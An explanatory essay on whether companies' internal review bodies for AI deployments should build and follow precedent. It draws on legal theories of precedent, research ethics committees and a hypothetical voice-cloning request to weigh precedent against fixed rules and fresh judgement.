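# Precedent and consistency in companies' internal reviews of AI deployments

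## What deployment review bodies decide, and what would count as precedent

A deployment review is an organisation's internal decision on whether it may release, sell or use an AI system, and on what conditions. The committee, office or group that makes or recommends the decision is a review body. In 2017 Microsoft set up an ethics committee to review new services, and Google and IBM followed in 2018, according to a Reuters story in Claims Journal (2021). These committees can turn down valuable business. In the autumn of 2020, a financial firm wanted Google's cloud business to build a system for judging who deserved a loan. Google's staff thought the market could grow to billions of dollars a year, but a committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers voted unanimously against the project.

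The next lender to ask for such a system might face reviewers who look up the refusal and either follow it or explain why not, or reviewers who have never heard of it. It is an open question whether review bodies build precedent that later reviewers can use or decide each case afresh, and the answer affects several groups.

Product teams want to know whether a product will pass review before they build it. Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024), in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, interviewed 17 practitioners across finance, health, technology and other sectors, and heard of approvals that were nearly instant and others that took more than a year. Members of the public rarely learn that a review took place, but it affects them, because two products with the same risk may carry different safeguards when different people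 sit on the panel. Reviewers can cite a past refusal and its written reasons when a sales team wants a quick approval. Thirteen of the 17 interviewees named the tension between responsible AI and profit as an obstacle.

### One request, from intake to file

In a hypothetical case, a bank wants its telephone line to answer in the voice of an actor from its advertisements, and asks an AI company to clone the voice. The review steps in this example loosely follow those in Google's outline of its reviews and in Microsoft's *Responsible AI*, an account of that company's internal process.

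At intake, the sales team fills in a form that covers who the customer is, what the voice will say, who will hear it, and where the recordings come from. Some answers trigger a fuller review. A request for a cloned voice that talks to people about their money should probably get one, since the same tool could help a fraudster.

The reviewer then analyzes the case by listing benefits and harms and consulting specialists in privacy, security and law. One possible harm here is that callers may think they are talking to a person. Another is that a thief who obtained the clone could call the bank's customers and ask for their passwords. The actor may also have agreed only to advertisements.

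The panel can then approve, refuse, or approve with conditions. It might approve on condition that the actor consents in writing, every call opens with a notice that the voice is synthetic, and the clone never asks for a password. Not every panel's decision is binding. Of the eight review boards that interviewees described to Hadley and colleagues, five could stop a project and three could only advise.

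Finally, the panel files a record of its decision. The record might be a single line, "voice service, approved with conditions", or two pages on what the panel knew and why it chose those conditions. Eight months later, an insurer asks to use a cloned voice to call customers who are behind on their premiums, and a panel with different members reviews the request. How the new panel can use the bank's case depends almost entirely on what the first panel recorded.

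At Microsoft, one review decision shaped a later one. Its reviewers examined Custom Neural Voice, a service that produces a nearly identical synthetic copy of a speaker's voice. The review led to restricted customer access, a defined set of acceptable uses, and technical safeguards to help ensure that the speaker takes part (Microsoft, 2022). Microsoft then announced similar controls for facial recognition and presented the reuse as a lesson from experience. It is less clear whether this amounts to precedent, because Microsoft described no duty on later reviewers to follow the voice decision or to explain a departure from it.

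### The bodies that decide

The bank's request would most likely go to a central responsible-AI office, whose permanent staff write the company's internal standards and advise product and sales teams on hard cases. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI is one example. Because such an office receives many of the difficult requests, it is the natural place to keep a record of them.

An executive council of senior managers may sit above the office to set direction and decide the cases with the widest reach. At Google, a council of senior executives decides cases that could affect several products.

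A safety group reviews new models, as opposed to new uses of existing ones, before release, chiefly for severe harms such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. At Google DeepMind, a Launch Review forum approves model releases, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). These groups work from safety frameworks, which are published documents that state a company's decision process, safeguards and thresholds. Thresholds are levels of capability or risk, written down in advance, that trigger specified safeguards or a halt.

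### Precedent, rule and habit

A precedent is a past decision that gives later reviewers a reason to decide a similar case the same way. Precedent has more force in English and American courts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, a later court there must follow an earlier ruling, even a wrong one, unless it has the power to overrule it. Schauer (2007), in *Why Precedent in Law (and Elsewhere) is Not Totally (or Even Substantially) About Analogy*, used this feature to distinguish precedent from analogy. Someone reasoning by analogy picks the past case that helps most with the present one, but a precedent constrains even a decision-maker who disagrees with it.

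No company needs to bind its reviewers that tightly, but past decisions still have to constrain them somewhat. If a past approval counts only when today's panel would have approved anyway, it adds nothing to the panel's own judgement.

Reviewers keep much of their freedom by distinguishing cases, which means declining to follow a precedent by naming a relevant difference. The insurer's panel could refuse because its voice clone would press people for money, whereas the bank's spoke to people who chose to call. It could not refuse merely because synthetic voices unsettle callers, since the bank's clone had the same problem. On one account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a court that relies on a factor already present in the earlier case implies that the earlier court was wrong. The insurer's panel may well think the bank's case was wrongly decided, and if so, it should overrule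 the precedent openly, provided it has the authority.

Unlike a precedent, a rule covers a class of cases in advance and in set words, such as "no cloned voice without the speaker's consent". A precedent is tied to one set of facts, so later readers have to work out how far it reaches. In the classic legal example, a woman fell ill after drinking from an opaque bottle of ginger beer that contained a decomposing snail, and the court held the manufacturer liable. That ruling could apply to drinks, to anything people consume, or to any article that can injure if someone makes it carelessly. The bank's approval raises the same question. It could be a precedent about banks, about telephone voices or about any imitation of a living person, and a later panel will have to look at the reasons for the approval to tell which.

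Legal philosophers disagree about how deep this difference goes. Some think precedents lay down rules. Distinguishing is hard to reconcile with that view, because a rule is meant to treat a class of cases alike despite small variations, and it can't do this well if any later court may narrow it on finding a new fact. Others think a precedent is a verdict on the balance of reasons in one case, which later courts must accept as correct. This second view seems to suit a review panel better, because the panel's members weigh the benefits and harms of a single request and are not trying to set general rules.

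An outsider can mistake reviewers' habits for precedent. If the same two reviewers handle every voice request for three years and think alike, their decisions will be consistent even if neither gives any weight to earlier cases. That consistency will end when they leave.

When reviewers decide ad hoc, rather than by precedent, they don't refer to earlier decisions and they leave nothing that later reviewers can apply. An ad hoc decision may still be careful and correct, and it is enough for many requests. Most court cases create no precedent either, because the parties agree on the law and dispute only what happened. Precedent is useful for the minority of requests that raise an unsettled question.

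### What makes a precedent usable

A past decision is a usable precedent if someone recorded its facts and reasons, later reviewers can find it, and those reviewers must either follow it or explain why they didn't.

1. Recorded facts. The file has to state whose voice it was, who would hear it and what it would say. A label like "voice, financial services" would match the insurer's request and tell its panel nothing.
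2. Recorded reasons. Google's cloud business once steered clear of a system to judge how stressed callers to a support line were from their breathing and tone of voice, because of the danger of racial or ethnic bias, as Fortune (2022) reported. A reviewer who knew only that Google had turned down a voice project for call centres might hold the refusal against the bank's clone. A reviewer who knew the reason would see that it concerned software that assesses callers, which the clone does not do.
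3. A way to find it. Microsoft has described an internal tool that logs every project. A log helps, but the insurer's panel would need to search by issue (impersonation, consent, calls about debt) as well as by product name.
4. Some weight in later cases. The panel must treat the earlier outcome as the starting point, so that the burden falls on whoever wants a different one.
5. A rule for departing. Someone has to settle who may depart from a precedent, on what grounds, and what they must write down when they do.

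A common-law judgment typically contains the facts, the disputed issue, the reasoning, the ruling and the result. A company could meet the first two requirements by copying that layout, but the other three depend on how it runs its reviews.

### Three kinds of consistency

Consistency means that similar cases get similar outcomes for similar reasons, across panels and over time. In *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, Schauer called the maxim of treating like cases alike a "largely useless tautology" without some substantive criterion of likeness. The bank's and the insurer's requests are alike if the criterion is the technology, but not if it is the voice's effect on the person on the line, so anyone who accuses a review body of inconsistency has to say which criterion they are using.

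Consistency across panels is the easiest kind to test, because a company can give two panels the same file in the same week and compare their answers. Consistency over time is harder to judge, because circumstances change between decisions. If the bank's request came back two years later and failed, the change would be justified if the panel had noticed that cloning had become cheap and voice fraud common, but not if it had simply forgotten its earlier view.

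Two panels can reach the same outcome for different reasons. Suppose both approve the bank's voice clone, one because the actor consented and the other because a regulator supervises the bank. A count of approvals and refusals would not reveal their disagreement until a second bank asked to clone the voice of its dead founder. The panel that relied on consent would then have to refuse or find some substitute for consent, while the panel that relied on the regulator could approve the request.

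None of this makes a decision right, because a review body can be consistently wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that consistency gives some reason to consult earlier decisions but does not support following mistaken ones.

### The evidence, and its nearest substitutes

There is little direct evidence from inside AI companies. Companies publish descriptions of their process, yearly counts and a few chosen cases, and Google has likened its own use of precedents to case law. Outsiders would need the files to compare similar cases. The interviews by Hadley and colleagues come closer to daily practice, but six of the eight boards they described were in health or finance and only one was in technology. Interviewees mentioned measures of success including the number of approvals, the number of registered tools and the absence of public failures, none of which would show whether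 two similar systems had received the same answer.

Better records exist for two comparable kinds of body. A research ethics committee (in the United States, an institutional review board, or IRB) must approve research on people before it starts. The Oversight Board, which Meta funds, rules on appeals against Meta's decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. Like a deployment review, both apply general principles to particular cases and weigh harms against benefits. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) counts the Oversight Board among existing AI ethics boards and suggests that such a board could vet model releases as an IRB vets research, but with a wider remit than protecting research subjects.

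The comparison is also imperfect in at least four ways, the most obvious being independence. Company reviewers usually work for the firm that profits if a deployment is approved, and even outside advisers can be ignored. Nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes tasers, resigned after the company announced taser-equipped drones for schools without consulting them. By contrast, the Oversight Board's rulings on content bind Meta. Ethics committees fall somewhere in between, since they often belong to the university or hospital whose research they review but have a legal duty behind them.

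The bodies also differ in how many cases they handle. Microsoft handled more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses and nearly 2,500 of generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). The Oversight Board picks a few cases from a very large pool of appeals and can write at length about each. It also publishes its reasoning, so outsiders can see when it contradicts itself. Ethics committees mostly deliberate in private, and company reviewers also have trade secrets to protect.

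Speed of change may matter most for precedent. Blood samples and questionnaires raise much the same issues from one decade to the next, but more than 30% of Microsoft's sensitive-use cases that year involved AI agents or other autonomous features. A case file from 2022 would provide little guidance on those. AI products also keep changing after approval, and interviewees told Hadley and colleagues that IRBs are not built for the long-term monitoring that deployed systems need.

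These differences affect how far each finding applies to company panels. If ethics committees treat like cases differently even with familiar material and a legal mandate, company panels have little reason to expect to do better. The Oversight Board's success is harder for companies to reproduce, because the Board has time and publicity that a busy internal office lacks. Companies do have one advantage, which is that a single firm can order all its panels to work from the same file, while ethics committees at separate hospitals often answer to no common office.

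## The case for deciding by precedent

Putting every panel's decisions in one file achieves little unless later reviewers have a reason to follow them. Rosenfeld (2020), in *Managing What You Can't Measure*, offered one for research ethics committees. He argued that nobody can measure how well such a committee does its job, because no system counts the harms that research causes to participants, and even a full count would be hard to trace back to the committees' decisions. Institutions measure the handling of paperwork instead. Rosenfeld wanted to hold the decisions themselves to a standard of consistency, under which a committee should decide similar issues the same way over time unless the facts of the study or a new ethical argument justify a difference. Deployment reviews are also hard to measure, since a fraud that never happened leaves no trace in a company's records.

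Under this standard, a panel can depart from precedent when circumstances change or when someone raises a point the earlier panel did not consider. Suppose a second bank asked for a cloned voice. The panel could refuse because a notice at the start of a call does little for a customer with dementia, if the first panel had never considered that. It could not refuse merely because this year's members are more cautious than last year's.

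Rosenfeld argues that American ethics committees are badly placed to meet this standard. A study comes back for review many times, sometimes before different members, and federal rules require the minutes to give reasons only for contested decisions. Minutes often contain the bare minimum, presumably to limit liability. Rosenfeld's article is an argument, though, and he did not test whether access to old decisions makes committees more consistent.

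### What applicants and reviewers gain

Fairness is the most intuitive argument for precedent. If one panel approves a bank's plan to use a cloned voice and a stricter panel rejects a rival's identical plan six months later, the rival loses business because of when it applied. Fairness does not require a panel to repeat a mistake, so the argument is strongest, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in cases with more than one acceptable answer. For example, when someone innocently buys stolen goods, some legal systems let the buyer keep them and others return them to the original owner. Both rules are defensible, but once a court has chosen one, the next buyer can fairly ask for the same treatment. Many deployment requests are probably like this, with benefits and harms so closely balanced that two careful panels could disagree.

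Some legal philosophers extend the argument to cases that do have a single right answer. Suppose the old panel approved, the new panel would refuse, and each has the same probability *p* of being right. Let *C* be the value of a correct decision, and *F* the extra value of treating two applicants alike when that treatment is correct. Refusing is then worth *pC*, and following the precedent is worth *p*(*C* + *F*), which is more whenever *F* is above zero. Even if the new panel is the better judge, with a 0.6 chance of being right against the old panel's 0.4, following the precedent is worth more as long as *F* is more than half of *C*. But nobody knows how to measure *F* against *C*, and the argument weakens as the new panel's advantage grows, which matters in AI because the new panel may know a great deal more after only a year.

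Precedent also preserves what a committee has learned when its members leave. *Clarifying how to deploy the public interest criterion in consent waivers* (Schaefer, Laurie and colleagues, 2020) is about ethics committees that may let researchers use health data without patients' consent. A 2015 Singapore law allows this only for research that would contribute to "the greater public good", which two committees could easily interpret differently. Schaefer and colleagues proposed that institutions compile summaries of decided cases and draw norms from them, so that a change of members does not substantially change the outcome. An advisory group on medical records in England and Wales had already adopted such a model. Company principles about fairness or social benefit are no more precise than the Singapore phrase, and past decisions could similarly show what they mean in practice.

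The same proposal shows how precedent could make reviews faster. Schaefer and colleagues wanted the full committee to hear waiver requests at first, because one or two members deciding alone might impose their own values. The committee could relax that requirement once enough cases had accumulated. This would be useful to a company that reviews thousands of products a year. After a full panel had spent an afternoon on the first product with a cloned voice, a single reviewer could handle the tenth by comparing it with the earlier decisions.

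When a committee gives written reasons for a refusal, the researcher can also challenge them on appeal, or change the study and apply again. Schaefer and colleagues also wanted committees to publish their reasons in aggregate, without identifying researchers, so that outsiders could criticise the system and committees could learn from it. Earlier decisions help reviewers too. Sherwin, a law professor at Cornell, argued that consulting them broadens judges' perspective and helps them foresee the consequences of a proposed rule. A panel considering a rule that a speaker's consent is always enough for approval could test it on ten past requests and see which ones it would have allowed.

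Product teams mostly want predictability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term "replicability" for outsiders' ability to make an informed judgement about how a decision is likely to go, based on the legal materials, the accepted ways of reasoning and the general culture of the decision-makers. A team that can read the bank's file would know to get the speaker's written consent before writing any code.

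Past decisions create legitimate expectations only where an institution already has a practice of following them, or some other good reason to do so. A firm that orders stationery from one supplier in January gives that supplier no right to expect another order in June. It is therefore circular to argue for precedent on the ground that teams expect and deserve consistency. Replicability avoids this problem because it is a reason to start following precedent. It can even justify following some mistaken decisions, although the value of predictability must be weighed against how bad the mistake was.

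Any panel that reads old files can get Sherwin's benefit, whether or not it follows them. But fairness and predictability require a precedent to count even when the panel doesn't find the earlier reasoning persuasive. In Schauer's terms, the precedent has to be a content-independent reason, as Edmundson (2008) explained in *Schauer on Precedent in the U.S. Supreme Court*.

### Horty's reason model

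A body that decides by precedent still has to know which decisions an old case rules out. In *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent*, Horty (2011) set out to explain how earlier decisions can constrain later courts and still leave them some freedom in new circumstances. His reason model treats a precedent as a ranking of reasons. Mullins (2026) restated the model for courts in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, and it also applies to a review panel.

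1. A factor is a relevant fact that favours one outcome, here approval or refusal.
2. A case consists of all the factors present, the outcome, and the reason, meaning the factors that the panel expressly relied on. The reason can leave out some of the factors that favoured the outcome.
3. A panel that approves for reason *R*, despite opposing factors *D*, ranks *R* above *D*. It also ranks *R* above any part of *D*, and it ranks any larger set of favourable factors that includes *R* above them too.
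4. A collection of cases is inconsistent if one case ranks a first reason above a second and another case ranks the second above the first.
5. A panel may make a new decision only if adding it to the collection leaves the collection consistent.

Suppose a later request contains *R* and has no opposing factor outside *D*. Any reason to refuse it would have to come entirely from *D*, and every such reason ranks below *R* under the earlier decision, so the panel must approve. If the request has an opposing factor that was absent from the earlier case, the panel may either approve it or distinguish it from that case by giving a reason for refusal that includes the new factor.

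Mullins illustrated this with animals on aeroplanes. A court holds that an airline did not discriminate when it refused to carry a passenger's crocodile, because the safety or hygiene risk outweighed the fact that the animal was on a leash or in a cage. Another passenger then sues over a dog that poses the same kind of risk. The second court can't rule for the passenger on the ground that the dog was on a leash, since the first court found that reason too weak to outweigh that risk. It can rule for the passenger on the ground that the dog is an assistance animal, which the crocodile was not.

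### The voice clone in three later requests

Courts in this model find for one side or the other, but review panels often approve with conditions. The simplest way to fit the bank's case into the model is to count each condition the bank has accepted as a factor in its favour. The bank then has three factors in its favour: the actor's consent, the notice to callers, and the help the line gives to blind customers who struggle with the app. Two factors count against it, the risk of fraud and the risk that some callers will still mistake the clone for a person. The panel approves, giving consent and notice as its reason, and so ranks those two together above both risks.

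| Request | Factors for approval | Factors against | What the panel may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank (the precedent) | Consent, notice, help for blind customers | Fraud risk, mistaken callers | Approved, citing consent and notice |
| Hotel chain | Consent, notice | Fraud risk, mistaken callers | Must approve |
| Insurer | Consent, notice | Fraud risk, mistaken callers, pressure to pay | May approve, or refuse by citing the pressure |
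| Pharmacy | Consent, notice | Fraud risk | Contradicts the bank's case if it refuses over fraud |

The hotel chain wants its booking line to answer in a retired newsreader's voice. The bank's precedent binds the hotel's panel because the bank's panel approved its case for a reason that also applies to the hotel. The hotel cannot point to any special help for blind customers, but the bank's panel did not rely on that. Under a rival account called the result model, which ignores stated reasons, a precedent binds only when the new case is at least as strong on all the facts. The hotel's panel would then be free to refuse, because the hotel's case lacks one factor that favoured the bank's.

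The insurer's panel may refuse because of the pressure to pay, which was absent from the bank's case. If it does, pressure to pay will rank above consent and notice in the collection, and consent and notice will still rank above fraud risk and mistaken callers. The refusal will also be a precedent, so a lender that wants to chase late repayments in a cloned voice, with only consent and notice in its favour, must expect a refusal too. If the lender's borrowers had asked for reminder calls, that would be a new factor in its favour, and a panel could approve.

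The pharmacy wants a cloned voice to tell callers when the shop is open. Its panel has just read about a wave of telephone scams and refuses because of the fraud risk. That decision ranks fraud risk above consent and notice, whereas the bank's does the reverse, so the collection of decisions is now inconsistent. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives an example of the damage, in which two conflicting decisions require a third case to be decided both ways. In a company, the next sales team seeking approval would cite the bank's decision, and a worried reviewer could answer with the pharmacy's.

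The pharmacy's panel may still be right about fraud. If the line also discussed prescriptions, the panel could distinguish the bank's case because a thief could use the clone to learn about a caller's illness. Without such a difference, the panel has to approve the deployment or get the bank's precedent overruled.

The example also shows a weakness of the basic model, in which a factor is either present or absent. The bank's file and the pharmacy's would both list "fraud risk", even if cloning a voice took an hour of recordings at the first decision and only ten seconds by the second. Mullins noted that other versions of the model handle factors that vary by degree. A panel that expects the technology to change should record the level of a risk as well as its existence.

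### What the test requires on file

Reviewers can apply this test only if the file includes the factors that were outweighed. If a panel approves the bank's request and records only consent and notice, the next panel cannot tell whether anyone considered fraud. Every objection would then look new, and any new objection is enough to distinguish the later case from the earlier one.

In the file, the panel also has to separate the reason for its decision from the other points in favour. As Mullins pointed out, the more factors a reason contains, the fewer later cases it covers. If the bank's panel had cited help for blind customers as well as consent and notice, its approval would not have covered the hotel. A panel that lists every benefit to look thorough therefore narrows its own precedent. Citing too few factors makes the precedent too broad, since an approval based on consent alone would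 cover requests that give callers no notice.

If a case file doesn't mention a factor, a panel can treat that factor as absent only if it knows that the first reviewers asked about it. Suppose a toymaker wants a cloned voice for a telephone story line, and the panel would like to refuse because children will hear it. That factor is new only if children didn't use the bank's line, and the bank's file may not mention children. An intake form that makes reviewers tick "no" as well as "yes" would remove the doubt with little extra work. Panels also need a common list of factors, or one will write "fraud" where another writes "impersonation", and a search for either term will miss the cases filed under the other.

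Dates matter because a panel cannot follow reasons that nobody has released yet. For this reason, *When Precedents Clash* (2024) does not treat a decision as binding on a court if it was issued in the same day or week as the court's own. Two panels that reach opposite answers in the same week have a consistency problem, but neither has disobeyed a precedent.

The American minutes that Rosenfeld described would fail most of these requirements, and a later committee could often compare only the facts and the outcome.

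### When an early decision was wrong

The most serious objection to deciding by precedent is that a review body makes its first decisions when it knows least, and those decisions then influence all later ones. This problem is worse for AI than for older technologies. Sales teams can cite a lax approval as easily as reviewers can cite a past refusal.

Distinguishing cannot solve this problem, because a panel that distinguishes a case accepts the earlier decision as correct. It also cannot accommodate the new ethical arguments that Rosenfeld would allow. If someone shows that a notice does almost nothing for callers with dementia, and the bank had such callers all along, the panel has learned that approving the bank's deployment was a mistake, but it has not found a difference between the bank and the next applicant.

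Courts correct mistaken precedents by overruling them, but they restrict who may do so and when. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a lower court can distinguish a higher court's decision but cannot overrule it. Appeal courts can generally overrule their own decisions in some circumstances, but they usually need more than a belief that the earlier court was wrong. Some require that it was "clearly" or "plainly" wrong. A company could similarly let any panel distinguish a precedent but allow only the central responsible-AI office or the executive council to overrule one.

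In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), the United States Supreme Court considered, among other things, whether a precedent had proved unworkable, whether later law had made it obsolete, and whether the facts it assumed had changed. All three questions concern things the earlier court could not have known. They fit the argument about equally reliable panels, since a later panel with better evidence is more reliable than the earlier one. A year of fraud reports would give the pharmacy's panel a case for overruling the bank's approval, but a change of members would not.

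These tests have not settled how the Supreme Court itself treats precedent, and they evidently do not stop a majority that is determined to depart from it. *Precedent as Permission*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, quotes Justice Brett Kavanaugh calling the Court's approach to precedent a "muddle". In 2022 the Court overruled *Casey*, along with *Roe v. Wade*, the abortion precedent that *Casey* had largely kept.

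American government agencies work under a looser rule, which probably suits a company better. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Supreme Court held that an agency may change its policy if it acknowledges the change and gives good reasons for the new policy. The agency does not have to prove that the new policy is better than the old one, but it must explain the change more fully when its new findings contradict the facts behind the old policy, or when people have relied heavily on that policy. A company's review body could correct its early mistakes quickly under this rule, as long as it acknowledged and explained each change.

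The body would also have to decide what happens to products it has already approved. When courts overrule a precedent, they normally apply the new rule to past events as well as future ones. A company that did the same would have to switch off the bank's line. That may be right if customers are losing money, but needlessly harsh if the danger is remote. Some institutions avoid part of the problem by declaring in advance that a decision sets no precedent. A panel facing an unfamiliar technology could do this with its first few approvals, but product teams would then have less guidance for planning.

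Panels can also overrule a decision without admitting it. Suppose the hotel's panel dislikes the bank's approval and says that the approval depended on the help for blind customers, although the first panel never cited that. Mullins recounted how the House of Lords did something similar to avoid a doctrine that denied workers compensation from their employer for injuries caused by a fellow employee. It confined the earlier cases to employees engaged in the same activity. If later panels may always add facts to an earlier reason, the stated reason no longer constrains anyone, and the reason model becomes equivalent to the result model. Mullins would treat the practice as a limited form of overruling. On that view, the hotel's panel would have to refer the bank's precedent to whoever has the authority to overrule it.

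## Three rival views: fixed rules, fresh judgement, and distrust of internal review

Some critics would say a company had chosen the wrong method even if it followed all of these rules for making, distinguishing and overruling precedents. One group would want the company to write its criteria before any case arrives, so that no panel needs to look up what an earlier panel decided. Another would let each panel judge its request afresh and accept that panels will sometimes disagree. A third doubts that any internal procedure can restrain the company that controls it.

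### Fixed rules

In *The job of ‘ethics committees’*, Moore and Donnelly (2018) defended a very pure form of rule-based review, in which committees check only whether a proposal complies with an established code and do not judge whether it is ethically acceptable. The two questions can have different answers, since a study may satisfy every clause of a code and still seem wrong to its reviewers. Moore and Donnelly would change the committees' name and mix of expertise to match the narrower job. They argued from practicality, publicity and the separation of powers.

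All three grounds also apply to a company. A written code gives the panel a definite task, while asking it to decide whether a cloned voice is "ethical" could lead to hours of argument. A sales team can read the code before it talks to a customer. And if the panel only applies the code, it can't make company policy while appearing to decide a single case.

Customers would find it harder to learn a company's position from a file of precedents than from fixed rules. To learn its position on cloned voices, a customer would have to read the bank's, the insurer's and the pharmacy's cases and work out which factors each panel relied on, and the company probably wouldn't let the customer see the files. Companies with safety frameworks avoid some of this problem by publishing thresholds before anyone has built a model that might cross them.

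The precedents a panel sets also depend on which cases happen to arrive. Schauer (2006), in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?*, thought this might be a serious defect in judge-made law. He suggested that, contrary to what lawyers usually suppose, a real dispute may more often mislead a judge than help in framing a good rule, because the judge takes the facts in the courtroom as typical of everything the rule will cover.

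Suppose the first cloned-voice request a panel sees comes from a charity that records people who are about to lose their speech to illness, so they can keep talking in their own voices. The panel gladly approves and gives the speaker's consent as its only reason. A lender that has paid an actor for the use of his voice in debt-collection calls can now cite that decision. The panel reviewing the lender's request could distinguish the two cases, but the precedent would initially favor the lender.

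In *Judges as Rulemakers*, Sherwin (2006) summarises Schauer's argument about how the damage can build up over time. A rule that gives the right answer 99 times in 100 is a good rule, but the hundredth case is the one people litigate, so a court that sees mostly such cases may change the rule needlessly. A court with more respect for precedent may keep a bad rule and extend it by analogy. A bad rule can also go uncorrected because people settle out of court when the law looks clear. Something similar could happen in a company. If a panel wrongly refuses one request, sales teams will probably stop bringing others like it, and no later panel will be able to correct the mistake.

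Some experimental evidence supports the worry about accident. In *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*, Troop and Lagnado (2025) gave 1,023 people, nearly all without legal training, pairs of life-or-death legal cases and varied which came first. For one pair, participants judged whether a patient who wished to die, and who had either multiple sclerosis or depression, could lawfully end his life in a hospital so that his organs could save others. Among those who saw the multiple sclerosis version first, 61 of 98 said yes to it, compared with 21 of 101 among those who saw the depression version first.

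Across the five studies, answers to one case in a pair stayed stable whichever came first, while answers to the other changed with the order. These answers sometimes moved away from the answer to the earlier case, so a simple wish to be consistent can't explain the effect. Troop and Lagnado studied people's own judgement and set aside the duty to follow earlier courts, so their result bears on how a line of precedent starts. It suggests that the start depends partly on the order in which cases happen to arise.

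Defenders of precedent can accept most of this and still doubt that written criteria would do better. *The Trouble with Cases* (Schauer and Zeckhauser, 2011) points out that rule-makers, too, often act after a notorious event, which may be as unrepresentative as any lawsuit. A company that drafted its voice policy in the week after a fraud scandal would be generalising from one case, just as the charity's panel did. Schauer did not conclude that legislatures make better rules than courts, because nobody had systematically compared their defects.

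Sherwin thought the wider view that judges get from old cases was itself a partial remedy. She also suggested that courts could wait until many decisions had endorsed a rule before treating it as binding. She acknowledged that she had no data for this.

The other reply is that fixed rules can't settle every case. Schaefer (2016) made this reply to Moore and Donnelly in *Code-consistent ethics review*. Whether a payment exploits volunteers, or whether a study's benefits justify its risks, depends on details of the study and its participants that no code can list in full. Schaefer proposed a hybrid in which the code sets hard limits and the committee uses its judgement within them.

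Combining a code with a committee's own judgement works because codes usually specify when the committee must reject a proposal and seldom when it must approve one. The committee has to refuse a study the code forbids, even one it admires, but it can also refuse a permitted study it dislikes without breaking the code. The code therefore rarely requires the committee to act against its conscience.

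Schaefer's hybrid leaves the committee discretion wherever the code doesn't require a refusal, so decisions can still be inconsistent there. The rule "No cloned voice without the speaker's consent" would stop some requests at once, but the bank, the hotel and the insurer all had consent, so their panels would still need a way to reach compatible answers. Fixed rules reduce the number of cases in which reviewers need precedent, and the dispute is mostly about how many such cases remain.

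### Fresh judgement

Other critics complain that precedent is already too much like a rule. In *Should the decisions of institutional review boards be consistent?*, Friesen, Yusof and Sheehan (2019) described what they called the decision-maker's dilemma, faced by anyone who regularly makes complex moral decisions. They can apply a set procedure to set inputs, which always gives the same answer for the same inputs but leaves out many morally relevant facts. Or they can use discretion and consider whatever seems relevant, in which case their decisions will vary. Friesen and colleagues chose discretion for ethics committees, knowing that it produces more inconsistency.

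Suppose a code caps payments to research volunteers at £100 in every study. That much for an afternoon would hardly matter to surgeons, but it might persuade people sleeping rough to accept a risk they would otherwise refuse. A committee with discretion can take account of who the volunteers are, but another committee may settle on a different sum for the same volunteers.

Friesen and colleagues argue from similarities between ethics review and criminal sentencing. Two people who steal the same amount may differ in motive, criminal record and remorse. A table that set prison terms by the amount stolen would be perfectly consistent, but most people would find it unjust. Friesen and colleagues would add safeguards to make discretionary decisions more consistent, as long as the safeguards left room for judgement.

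The ethical review of animal experiments offers a further reason to be wary of algorithms. Some decision aids score each harm and benefit of an experiment and accept or reject it on the total. *A scoping review of ethical decisions and decision tools* found that such scores suggest an accuracy that nobody can achieve, and warned against pursuing consistency at the expense of ethically acceptable decisions.

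But the sentencing comparison can also support the other side. American judges had almost unlimited discretion over sentences until the 1970s, and guidelines later narrowed it. *Questioning Blackmun's Thesis* used statistical simulations to test whether more uniform sentences must be less fair. Guidelines can introduce bias, but they also reduce the variation between judges, which makes sentences fairer. In the simulations, the gain from lower variation often outweighed the harm from bias.

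A standard formula in statistics shows how this can happen:

average squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right level of safeguards for a request can be placed on a ten-point scale. Panels that judge afresh are right on average, but half are two points too strict and half are two points too lax, so their mean squared error is 4. A fixed rule that overlooks one relevant fact is always one point off, so its mean squared error is only 1. If the missing fact were worth three points, the rule's error would be 9 and fresh judgement would be more accurate. Whether rules or fresh judgement are worse therefore depends on how much reviewers' judgements vary and how much the missing facts matter.

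People who have discretion don't always enjoy it. In interviews for *The challenges of being imperfect*, many judges and prosecutors described feeling abandoned when they decided on sentences. They had occasional advice from colleagues, but no structured guidance and no aggregated data on what other courts had done. They also thought general norms were too crude for individual cases. A file of past decisions would seem to suit them better than a sentencing table or no guidance.

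There are options between the two that Friesen and colleagues described. In England and Wales, guidelines take judges through the same steps but leave them discretion over the final sentence, according to the Sentencing Council's *A review of consistency in sentencing*. Precedent is another compromise. A panel that can distinguish earlier cases never has to ignore a new fact, but it can't weigh the same factors differently just because its members have different instincts. The disagreement with Friesen and colleagues is therefore only about whether a new panel should be free to reweigh old considerations.

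### Differences worth keeping

Edwards, Ashcroft and Kirchin (2004), in *Research Ethics Committees: Differences and Moral Judgement*, gave three arguments that some differences between committees are legitimate. The justice argument is that populations differ, so committees serving different places may fairly reach different answers. The moral pluralism argument is that there is no single scale on which to weigh, say, privacy against medical progress, so two committees can weigh them differently without either being mistaken. The due process argument is that the way a committee reaches its decision matters morally, as well as the decision itself. McGuinness, in *Research ethics committees*, likewise put fair procedure first and did not see inconsistent outcomes as a sign of failure.

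The justice argument is weak when two panels at one head office review products for the same market. Where markets differ, a panel can record the difference as its reason for not following the earlier case.

The objection from moral pluralism is harder to answer, and it also undermines the calculation above, which assumes there is a right answer that panels can miss. But the fairness argument for repeating the first panel's answer is strongest when both answers are acceptable. *Roles and the Moral Practice of Precedent* extends the predictability argument to judges who keep changing their minds on the same question, although there is no general formula for when stability should take priority.

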